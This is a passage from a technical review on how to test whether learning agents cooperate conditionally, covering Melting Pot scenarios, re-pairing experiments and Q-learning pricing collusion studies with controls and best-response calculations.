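Sometimes an agent can't observe its partner's moves at all. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) extends an earlier version of the work above to this case. In its game Fishery, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting the young fish go.

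The agent judges its partner by its own total reward. It simulates games with a cooperative partner and games with a selfish one, and uses the results to set a reward threshold for each point in the game. It cooperates when its total is above the threshold and defects when its total is below. In Fishery, this agent cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

The researchers also tested it in Pong, in both the usual version and a risky one. In the risky version, a player that concedes a point has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 20 points, so the average loss is 2 points, as in the usual version.

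| Agent under test | Game | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by its own rewards | Pong | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Judges by the partner's moves | Pong | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Judges by its own rewards | Risky Pong | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Judges by the partner's moves | Risky Pong | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In risky Pong, the agent that relies on its own rewards looks much more like an indiscriminate cooperator, because it can't tell a defector from a run of ordinary luck within a game of 1,000 steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, under certain conditions, defecting against such an agent eventually brings no advantage. A short test can therefore make a conditional cooperator look unconditional, so the experimenter should repeat the test with longer games if rewards are noisy.

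An experimenter can also find out which kind of evidence an agent uses. Suppose the lake produces fewer fish while the partner keeps cooperating. An agent that judges by its rewards may start to defect, unless it adjusts its threshold. Extra fish should bring it back to cooperation, even if the partner is still taking the young ones.

### Melting Pot's scripted partners

A set of probes with only pure cooperators and defectors omits most of the partners in the matrix-game battery. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022) has a much wider range, with more than 250 test scenarios in over 50 games. In its terminology, a game's map, objects and rules are the substrate, the agents under test are the focal population, and the partners they have never met are the background population. The focal agents can train on the substrate for any length of time, so a poor result should not be due to an unfamiliar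 map.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers, and the scenario tests whether the group's cooperation survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the scenario often tests whether the agent can fit in with their habits. In one game, sixteen players plant berries, which ripen faster the more of the field is a single colour. Four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve strangers that plant green, and have to go along with green to do well.

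Resident mode is the weaker test of how an agent treats strangers. In one scenario, seven focal agents play an eight-player prisoner's dilemma with one unconditional cooperator. Agapiou and colleagues point out that most of the group's return depends on how the seven treat one another.

They trained many of the background players with ordinary reinforcement learning and built others, called "puppets", in two stages. First they trained a network to pursue any of several simple goals, switching the goal at random and rewarding the network for following it. Then they wrote a short script that chose the goal according to events in the game. One puppet in Clean Up is a conditional cooperator because its script makes it clean only when other players are cleaning.

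A scripted partner may still fail to follow its script when it meets an unfamiliar agent. In *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the designers tested each candidate partner for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents, some familiar and some not, and rejected any that did not behave as intended. A similar check would have caught the grim agent in Coins.

### Ten partners for a spatial prisoner's dilemma

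Melting Pot's closest equivalent to the matrix-game battery is a two-player game called "Prisoners Dilemma in the matrix: Repeated". Players walk around collecting green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. When one player fires a beam at the other, the game rewards both according to what they have collected, using Axelrod's payoffs. Their collections then reset, and they start again. Trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode.

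Cooperation here is a matter of degree. Each player starts with one token of each colour, and its share of green tokens acts as its probability of cooperating. A player that collects four more green tokens has five out of six, a cooperation weight of 83%. If both players do this, each gets about 2.8 points instead of the 3 they would get for full cooperation. A player that fires without collecting anything has a weight of 50%, so an impatient player can look like one that is partly cooperating.

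Agapiou and colleagues provide ten test partners for this game:

| Partner | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Either a cooperator or a defector, chosen at random | Whether the agent works out which one it has met |
| Usually cooperates | Whether the agent exploits a partner that never retaliates |
| Usually defects | Whether the agent stops cooperating |
| Grim trigger | Whether the agent refrains from defecting even once |
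| Grim trigger that allows one defection | Whether the agent stops short of a second defection |
| Tit-for-tat | Whether the agent keeps cooperation going, or restores it after a lapse |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional extra defections | Whether the agent forgives isolated defections |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Whether the agent withdraws cooperation late in a game |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Whether the agent retaliates and then makes peace |
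| The same, with occasional extra defections | Whether the agent can also keep the peace |

The partners that defect until punished extend the probes in earlier sections. An agent that always cooperates never punishes them, so they exploit it for the whole game. Grim trigger punishes them but never benefits when they stop defecting.

An agent that plays strict tit-for-tat may also do badly. Suppose its partner in the plain prisoner's dilemma defects until it is punished once, then switches to tit-for-tat. The agent's next move still copies the partner's last defection. Depending on the partner's first move after switching, the two either keep defecting or take turns exploiting each other. To restore steady cooperation, one of them has to cooperate without waiting for the other to cooperate first.

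Some of Melting Pot's other games include scenarios that act as controls. In Territory: Inside Out, players claim walls by painting them. One scenario adds an idle player to a group of four focal agents. The group might do well there because it sensibly shares the unclaimed space, or because it never noticed the idle player. Another scenario puts one focal agent among four idle players, and an agent that notices them can claim far more territory. If the focal agents do well in the first scenario and badly in the second, they probably weren't responding to the idle player.

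### Why average return is a poor measure

Melting Pot scores a scenario by the average return of the focal agents, which is a reasonable measure of success but doesn't indicate their disposition. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that defecting throughout gives the highest return with the partner that usually cooperates. Cooperating gives the highest return with a partner that plays grim trigger, so a high score shows exploitation in one scenario and restraint in the other.

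Averaging over scenarios makes this worse. Take the ten-round prisoner's dilemma and average each agent's scores against always-defect, suspicious tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat:

| Agent under test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Opportunist | 29.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23.5 |
| First-round convention | 22.5 |
| Always-cooperate | 21.8 |
| Always-defect | 21.0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 20.8 |
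| Grim trigger | 20.5 |

Always-cooperate and always-defect score less than a point apart, although their dispositions are opposite. Two conditional cooperators score below always-defect. The same agents would also rank differently with a different mix of partners.

Rescaling the scores can add another distortion. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled each return so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was usually an agent that moved at random, and the best was usually one trained directly on the test scenario. In Coins, the random agent's raw score was hugely negative. Suppose it was −100, the best agent's was 10 and that of an agent that grabs every coin was 0. The coin-grabber's rescaled score would be 0.91. Something like this happened in their results. Every algorithm they tested appeared to do well in Coins, but when they watched the agents play, they saw that none had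 learned to cooperate.

Those baselines used standard algorithms without careful tuning and are now mainly of historical interest. Versions rewarded for the whole group's return did worse overall than selfish versions. However, they did best in the prisoner's dilemma games, and only they learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up.

### The Melting Pot contest

In a public contest in 2023, designers optimised their agents for average return. According to Trivedi and colleagues, 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which tested their agents in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The scenarios came from four games: an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, the berry-planting game and a version of Territory. Eight teams beat the best of the earlier baselines.

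The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game by hand instead of using a trained agent. These included rules for telling its own agents from strangers. The two highest-ranked teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. Among eight entries that the organisers analysed in more detail, the one with the best overall score was the worst at the prisoner's dilemma.

High-scoring entries also often left the background players with low returns. In one Territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared the land peacefully. Judged by their own scores alone, they would seem to cooperate excellently. The organisers concluded that future contests should rank entries game by game and use several measures of social welfare.

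Reporting the partner's return alongside the agent's would reveal much of this behaviour. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an always-cooperate partner gets 30 points when paired with tit-for-tat and none when paired with an opportunist.

### Inferring abilities from contest scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to get more detail from the contest results. The organisers had labelled each scenario with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Some labels always appeared together, so nobody could estimate their effects separately. Tešić and colleagues dropped the duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, coping with time pressure, acting as a visitor and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

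For each entry, their statistical model estimates seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and a "base chance", ρ, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. Each factor is the corresponding θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it doesn't.

Trivedi and colleagues' top-scoring entry had an estimated base chance ρ of 0.84 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.42. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is ρ⁷, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the predicted score halves to 0.14. Its estimate for acting as a visitor was 0.97, so that demand slightly raises the predicted score.

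Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders, but the leaders had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues suggest that top entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities.

The base chances are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. Because many of the demands are rare, most of the seven factors in a typical scenario equal the base chance, so an entry with a high average score will almost automatically get a high base chance. The hand-written winner, the uneven results across games and the low returns of the background players are more direct evidence.

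The ability names can also mislead. "Reciprocity" here means scoring well in scenarios that somebody labelled as requiring reciprocity. The model uses only the scores and the labels, so it doesn't measure whether an agent withdrew cooperation after a defection. An agent that reciprocates perfectly but often gets lost on the map would get a low reciprocity estimate. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. If a label appears mostly in one game, a low ability may only mean that the entry was bad at that game.

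To find out whether an entry reciprocates, someone would have to compare its behaviour in the recorded episodes before and after a background player defected, with a control in which the same player kept cooperating.

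## Telling a convention of a pair from a rule an agent carries

Two agents may cooperate perfectly through a pattern that works only between them. To test for this by re-pairing, the experimenter trains several pairs separately, turns learning off and matches agents from different pairs. Each new partner learned the same game in the same way and cooperated just as well with its own training partner, so if cooperation now fails, it probably depended on something peculiar to the original pairs.

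### Taking turns in the wrong order

In one game, each of two players either claims a prize or yields it. If one claims and the other yields, the claimer gets 5 points and the other player gets 1. They get 2 each if both yield and 0 each if both claim. Taking turns claiming the prize gives each player an average of 3 points per round, the most they can get while sharing equally.

Suppose a trained agent claims in odd rounds and its training partner claims in even rounds. The experimenter then matches it with an agent from another pair that learned to take turns, and this second agent happens to claim in odd rounds too. When these two agents play, both claim in odd rounds and both yield in even rounds. They average 1 point each, although each took turns perfectly in training.

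That score could suggest that the agent refuses to cooperate with strangers. We can check this by pairing the agent with a partner that adapts to its turn order. This partner yields in round 1 and then repeats the agent's previous move, so it claims whenever a turn-taking agent yields. The table shows the tested agent's average points over ten rounds, alongside those of two agents that never take turns.

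| Agent under test | Partner claims in even rounds | Partner claims in odd rounds | Partner adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in odd rounds | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Always claims | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Always yields | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The turn-taking agent regains its 3 points as soon as its partner adapts to it, so its low score with the stranger came from a clash between two conventions. An agent that always claims scores worst with the adaptive partner, because that partner claims in return.

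The experimenter should look at each match separately. If training runs settle on either order equally often, half the re-paired matches will average 3 and the other half 1. The overall average will then be 2, which no match produced and which two agents that always yield would also get.

### Shifted timing and relabelled moves

Agents can keep taking turns in more than one way. One might count rounds and claim in the odd ones. Another might claim in round 1 and then repeat its partner's previous move. With a partner that claims in even rounds, these two agents make identical moves. To tell them apart, the experimenter can have the partner yield one extra time, here in round 8, and then carry on taking turns:

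| Round | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's script | Claim | Yield | Yield | Claim | Yield | Claim | Yield |
| Agent that counts rounds | Yield | Claim | Yield | Claim | Yield | Claim | Yield |
| Its points | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent that copies its partner | Yield | Claim | Yield | Yield | Claim | Yield | Claim |
| Its points | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

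The counting agent never recovers from the shift. The copying agent is coordinating with its partner again by round 9, so it carries a rule that works with either order. But the rule would have failed if the partner had also been a copying agent, because both would have kept yielding after round 8.

Relabelling tests whether cooperation depends on the form of a move. Suppose there are two buttons for yielding, left and right, which earn the same reward, and the training partner always used the left one. The experimenter substitutes a partner that presses the right button in the same rounds. If the agent stops taking turns, its cooperation depended on the button. But a network may respond oddly to any input it has never seen, so the test is fairer with a button that came up occasionally during training, for example through exploration.

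### Pricing agents that appeared to punish

The most thorough use of such tests so far concerns simulated markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning agents set prices for two firms selling similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. With prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

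and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped.

If each firm responds only to the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925. By the formula above, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

The agents chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and could see only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so a trained policy is a table with 225 entries. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs, usually stopping when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

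They measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. Their pairs averaged 0.85. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who re-examined the experiment in 2026, used a similar index based on prices:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

Their trained pairs averaged 0.669 on the price scale, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. Two firms that both charge 1.775 would score about 0.87 on the profit scale, close to the other agents' 0.85, so the two sets of agents were behaving much alike.

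To find out what kept these prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a pair settle, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period to whatever level would earn it the most in that period. The rival kept to its learned policy, and the first agent returned to its own afterwards. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, reducing the agent's discounted profits by 3–4%.

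Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation. Economists normally use "collusion" only for high prices that a scheme like this keeps in place. If prices are high only because sellers fail to notice better options, a more capable competitor could undercut them.

### Controls on the response to a price cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and got the same pattern. When one firm was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both firms returned to their earlier price or cycle of prices, after an average of 4.7 periods. They then used the frozen policies to find out what this pattern is evidence of.

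They began by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. If the agents' scheme were meant to punish price cuts, a price rise should not start a price war. Yet the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found that agents could settle on prices that were worse for them than the competitive level, and punish departures from those prices.

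This control shows that the response is not specific to undercutting. The agent may still follow a rule of retaliating against any departure from the usual price, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium. An experimenter cannot run the control in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner that is already cooperating cannot make a more cooperative move.

Another control was the cooperative grim partner described earlier, which 77% of the agents undercut. Undercutting this partner raises an agent's profit for one period, after which profits stay at the competitive level, so a patient opportunist would not do it. Neither would an agent that defects only in retaliation. The result is evidence that most of these agents had neither disposition, but it doesn't show that they were trying to exploit the partner. An agent used to a lower price than the grim partner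 charged may just have been moving to its usual price.

The agents also played eight other scripted partners, and the collusion index averaged 0.155 across all nine. It ranged from 0.12 with a partner that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 with one that always charged the monopoly price, so a partner's steady cooperation made little difference.

### Why prices return

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the return to high prices after a price cut looked like forgiveness after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked whether that return depended on the price cut at all. Two frozen policies that see only the agents' last prices completely determine their next ones. From any of the 225 possible price combinations, the pair must therefore end up repeating either one combination or a cycle of them. When the researchers followed every starting combination, all 225 led to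 the same repeated combination or cycle in 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%).

Those pairs return to their usual prices after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is no evidence that the agents were responding to the cut. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing, with 92% of their pairs returning from every situation, but they took it as a sign that cooperation resumes reliably after any deviation.

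Both readings fit a return from everywhere, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The table follows two copies of each strategy after a disturbance.

| Two copies of | After one player defects | After both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Cooperate at once | Cooperate at once |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | Cooperate at once |
| Tit-for-tat | Take turns defecting for ever | Defect for ever |
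| Grim trigger | Defect for ever | Defect for ever |

Only pairs in which both agents play always-cooperate, or both play win-stay lose-shift, return to cooperation from every situation. Win-stay lose-shift retaliates and always-cooperate doesn't, so this return doesn't show whether the agents retaliate. To find out, the experimenter has to look at the moves they make before cooperation resumes.

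The next control asked how often a return would happen without any training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values and disturbed them in the same way:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned to the exact earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate end points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
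| Returns to prices with an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random policies, which contain no scheme, returned in 70% of trials, so an experimenter can't conclude from a return alone that the agents learned it. Training did make returns faster, more reliable and more likely to end at high prices.

This comparison concerns only the return. The rival's price cut looks much less like chance. A policy that chose a random price in an unfamiliar situation would charge less than 1.775 about 60% of the time and average 1.70. The trained rivals lowered their prices in 99% of pairs, by 0.30 on average.

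The agents' 225-entry tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule, so table size doesn't explain the failure to find one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules into the same kind of table. The first charges the competitive price whenever its rival's last price was too low, and otherwise cooperates. The second is the grim pricing rule mentioned earlier. They tested both against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then cooperated again. The first rule punished for exactly five periods, and the grim rule never stopped punishing. However, this doesn't show that Q-learning could have found either rule.

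### Re-pairing the pricing agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then randomly paired agents from different training runs in 2,000 matches. The collusion index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the matches settled below the competitive price. The change of starting point can't explain the fall, because nine in ten of the original pairs returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

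Matches between agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138. This suggests that the agents' poor results weren't merely due to being used to different prices.

This last result depends on starting the matches from all 225 situations. Suppose that two pairs had both settled on 1.78, with every firm charging that price in every period. If one agent from each pair were matched and started at 1.78, each would see what it saw in training and keep charging 1.78. An experimenter who started them only there would find perfect cooperation and could easily conclude that it had survived re-pairing, even though the agents lacked a shared way of getting to that price from anywhere else.

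Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already re-paired frozen agents in a version of this market with 20 prices. The original pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on a profit-based index in training, but the agents charged competitive prices on average when re-paired. Letting the frozen agents play for longer didn't restore the higher prices. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by an average of 72%.

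The researchers traced the failure to differences in how pairs responded to situations outside their usual play. Two pairs that differed only in their random seed could settle on the same high prices and still respond differently to a price cut. In one example, only one of the two pairs returned to its high price from every situation. When they combined an agent from each pair, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the price both pairs had charged in training.

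They also trained agents that could see only their own last price. These agents charged high prices in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs, and kept doing so when paired with strangers. Their collusion index after re-pairing was almost the same as in training.

Agents with no information about what their partner did can pass the re-pairing test, even though they can't be reciprocating. The test shows whether cooperation depends on a particular partner, but it can't distinguish reciprocity from indiscriminate cooperation, so an agent that passes still has to play a partner that defects.

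The ordinary pricing agents are harder to classify. An agent's price clearly depends on what its training partner does, which is a mark of conditional cooperation. But high prices mostly disappear when the agent is paired with a stranger or a scripted cooperator, as you would expect from a convention. Each agent responds to its partner's moves, but its responses sustain high prices only in combination with its training partner's.

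### Whether undercutting would pay

Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut lasted one period, and the agent then went back to its learned policy. A longer deviation may be profitable even when a one-period deviation isn't. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma punishes a defection for one round and then cooperates, whatever happened during the punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and then 0, which is less than the 6 points it would get by cooperating twice. If it defects in every round, its payoff alternates between 5 and 1. That averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation, and is worth slightly more if future points count for less. A tester who tried only a single defection might wrongly conclude that the agent can never gain by defecting.

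Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore worked out the best possible response to each frozen partner. Let s stand for the last two prices, f(s) for the partner's next price and π(p, f(s)) for the agent's profit from charging p. The most that the agent can earn from s onward is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + 0.95 V(p, f(s))]

where 0.95 is the discount factor. There is one such equation for each of the 225 situations, and a computer can solve them together exactly. The solution allows for everything the partner will do in response.

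The one-period cut lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), bringing an average gain of 0.035 in the first period and discounted losses of 0.208 afterwards. But the best deviation increased an agent's total discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and in one case by 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing the best response to their partner, and in only one pair were both agents doing so.

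These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both agents were playing best responses in about half of their pairs. In the situations that arose in normal play, the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. They concluded that even a clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation measured the gain from changing a single move and then returning to the learned policy. If so, both results can be right, because small gains add up when an agent deviates repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain in every period worth 0.9% of total profit adds up to about 18%.

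*Artificial Collusion*, which Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel published in *Management Science* in June 2026, treats the same problem theoretically. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Artificial Collusion* shows that the whole pattern of a price cut, retaliation, recovery and a net loss can come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. Den Boer and his co-authors concluded that a proper test has to check every possible deviation, and did so for a market with two prices. Each agent there faces four situations and so has only 16 possible policies, but with 15 prices the number of policies rises to 15²²⁵, which has 265 digits. Solving for the best response avoids listing them all, because it finds the most profitable deviation directly.

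The best-response calculation rules out the claim that the rival's retaliation is strong enough to deter an opponent that plans ahead. It is less informative about the agent's disposition, because a conditional cooperator can still be exploitable. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, cooperates conditionally, but an opponent can exploit it indefinitely by defecting every other round.

### The case for genuine collusion

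Calvano and colleagues had more evidence than the price cut and the recovery. They also trained agents in settings where punishment couldn't work. If an agent places less weight on the future, the threat of lower profits later should matter less to it. As they reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index fell from more than 0.8 to 0.16. Agents with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate at all, also made only modest extra profits. (An index of about 0.12 can arise simply because the exact competitive price isn't among the 15 available.)

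This is good evidence that high prices in this market depend on memory and on the weight given to future profits. Punishment would explain both dependencies. But memory also lets a pair settle into a pattern that only they share, so the result is consistent with a convention too.

The researchers also looked at small forced price cuts. In the period after such a cut, both agents lowered their prices further, including the one that had made the cut. Calvano and colleagues argued that this would make little sense if the pair were just drifting back to its resting point. But a table of prices can lead back to that point indirectly. From almost any starting point, the pair they mapped in detail moved towards low prices first and then raised them. That could be a punishment for every kind of deviation, or simply the route this pair learned.

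They also found that retaliation was harsher under the training settings that produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation would arise if retaliation supports high prices. It would also arise if some settings merely led agents to settle on higher prices, because prices would then have further to fall when agents retaliate.

An experiment that removes retaliation would be more informative than a correlation. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) came close to this in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. During training, they penalised an agent according to how much its behaviour differed depending on whether its rival had cooperated or defected. Collusion fell substantially. However, their method also pushes the agents' estimates towards the competitive outcome, and that may be what lowered prices, rather than the removal of retaliation. They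 also describe the idea that these agents follow a punishment scheme as an "empirically motivated modeling assumption".

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how learning agents can cooperate without retaliation. Its agents play the prisoner's dilemma, remember nothing about earlier rounds and keep a single estimate of the value of each move. While both cooperate, occasional experiments make defecting look attractive, so one agent switches and the other soon follows. Both then learn that defecting brings low rewards. Because they rarely try cooperating while they learn this, their estimates of its value stay at the high level reached when both were cooperating, and they return to it. The cycle disappears if the agents update their estimates for all moves at the same speed. This can't be the whole explanation for Calvano and colleagues' results,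 since the agents without memory in that study earned little extra.

### What freezing the agents leaves out

When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their agents, they left learning on and turned off only random exploration. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, and they described the original coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The index then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored much of the collusion, though they thought this relearning was too slow to be practical for real firms.

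The re-paired agents may have recovered quickly because they carried something useful over from their first partnership. But they also learned without random exploration, while the original agents could settle down only once their exploration had nearly ended. A fairer comparison would be with untrained agents that also learn without exploration.

Since both agents were learning, it's also unclear which of them adapted. In the turn-taking example, only the partner changed, so the recovery showed that the original agent could cooperate with a stranger. The equivalent here would be to freeze one pricing agent and let only its new partner learn.

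If a system keeps learning while in use, its learning process can respond to the partner. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studied agents that can't see their rival's past moves. In his model, they can settle into cooperation but drift to less cooperative moves when a rival takes advantage of them, because cooperating then earns less. Stopping such an agent's learning for a test would remove this response, and the frozen policy would look indiscriminate.

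### How far the pricing results extend

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested one kind of agent in one market, with one demand formula and one discount factor. They trained most pairs for a fixed two million periods instead of waiting for the policies to settle. To see whether this mattered, they trained five more pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. The main results held, but the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. The 10.4% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs.

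Training length may matter more when there are more prices to learn about. With training time fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their collusion index, which is based on prices, fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but theirs is based on profits. This difference explains only part of the gap, because two firms charging the same price with a price index of 0.24 would have a profit index of about 0.37.

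In simpler settings, the same learning method can produce a recognisable rule. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in a more stylised market learned win-stay lose-shift, as Bertrand and colleagues' agents did in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that learned this rule in separate runs of the prisoner's dilemma would be cooperating within two rounds of being paired with each other, whatever had happened before. When people played against the market agents, the outcomes varied greatly because people used very different strategies.

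Forced price rises, scripted partners and re-pairing require only the agents' moves, so they work equally well for neural networks. Following every situation to its end does not work for them, because a network with a long memory may never meet the same situation twice. It is also usually impossible to calculate the exact best response to such a network. The closest substitute is to train a new agent against the frozen one, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins.

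## Varying what the agent is told or shown about its partner

The pricing agents in the previous section could see only their rivals' prices. Many agents can also see an identity cue, which is a label, colour, name or reputation that carries information about the partner apart from its moves in the current game. Pairing such an agent with a stranger changes the cue and may also change the behaviour the agent faces. To find out which change matters, the experimenter has to vary them separately.

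### Crossing behaviour with identity

The basic design combines two kinds of behaviour with two cues. For example, a reciprocating partner and a defecting one each play some games in the training partner's colour and others in an unfamiliar colour. Suppose the agent under test cooperates at these rates:

| | Partner reciprocates | Partner defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cue | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
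| Unfamiliar cue | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.475 | |

The effect of the cue is 0.925 − 0.125 = 0.80, and the effect of the partner's behaviour is 0.575 − 0.475 = 0.10, so the agent is mainly responding to the cue. It looks like a reciprocator in self-play because it meets only familiar partners that reciprocate, and it cooperates with them 95% of the time. Replacing the training partner with an unfamiliar defector would reduce cooperation from 0.95 to 0.05, which an experimenter could easily mistake for proof of reciprocity.

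The experimenter should report all four rates, because different rules can produce the same two effects. An agent that cooperates only with familiar reciprocators might have a rate of 0.95 with them and 0.05 with everyone else. An agent that gives some weight to both familiarity and reciprocation might have a rate of 0.95 with familiar reciprocators, 0.50 with partners that meet only one of the two conditions, and 0.05 with partners that meet neither. Both agents have a cue effect of 0.45 and a behaviour effect of 0.45.

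A reciprocating partner also complicates the comparison, because it reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent plays ordinary tit-for-tat with familiar partners and suspicious tit-for-tat with strangers, so the cue changes only its opening move. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, it cooperates 100% of the time if the partner looks familiar and 50% if it doesn't. With a partner that always defects, the rates are 10% and 0%. Averaged over the two partners, the cue effect is 0.30, most of which comes from the tit-for-tat partner retaliating against the opening defection. The first round gives a cleaner measure, because the partner has not yet reacted to the agent. In later rounds, the experimenter can compare the agent's responses to the same previous moves.

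As with the relabelled buttons in the previous section, the test is fairer if the stranger's colour appeared in training. The partners with that colour should have behaved much like the familiar partner, or the agent may have learned that the colour predicts defection.

### Handshakes in the prisoner's dilemma

An experimenter can reassign a colour or a name at will, but testing a signal that agents produce through their own moves takes more work.

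In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found signals of this kind in strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train finite state machines, which are rules with a fixed number of internal states. The algorithm rated each candidate by its chance of taking over a small population that started as half copies of the candidate and half copies of one of 150 opposing strategies. Players that scored higher in the game were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random member.

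Two of the three machines developed a "handshake", an opening sequence that identifies copies of the same strategy. One, TF1, opens with C, C, D and then cooperates if its partner has played the same opening. Two copies of the other, TF2, play C, D, D and then cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs, a pair of TF1 players would score 28 each over ten rounds and a pair of TF2 players 26 each, compared with 30 for unbroken cooperation.

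Knight and colleagues attribute these handshakes, which nobody programmed, to the training objective, which rewarded a strategy for helping its copies at the expense of others. Machines trained to maximise their own total payoff did not develop handshakes. Neither did the third machine trained for takeover, so the takeover objective does not guarantee one. That machine was trained in a smaller population and with a 1% rate of random errors, which may have made a signal less reliable.

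A handshake has to include a defection, because any strategy that never defects first would also produce a run of cooperative moves. The defection lowers a strategy's score with strangers, but it can protect the group. In populations of 14, TF1 and TF2 ranked second and third out of 164 strategies at resisting takeover by a single newcomer, but only 46th and 30th at taking over a population themselves.

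### Replaying and scrambling the signal

A handshake strategy can look like a defector when tested against the usual probe partners. For example, only one of the other strategies in the study got TF1 to cooperate, and it took about 20 rounds. An experimenter can test whether an agent is waiting for a signal by scripting a partner to give it.

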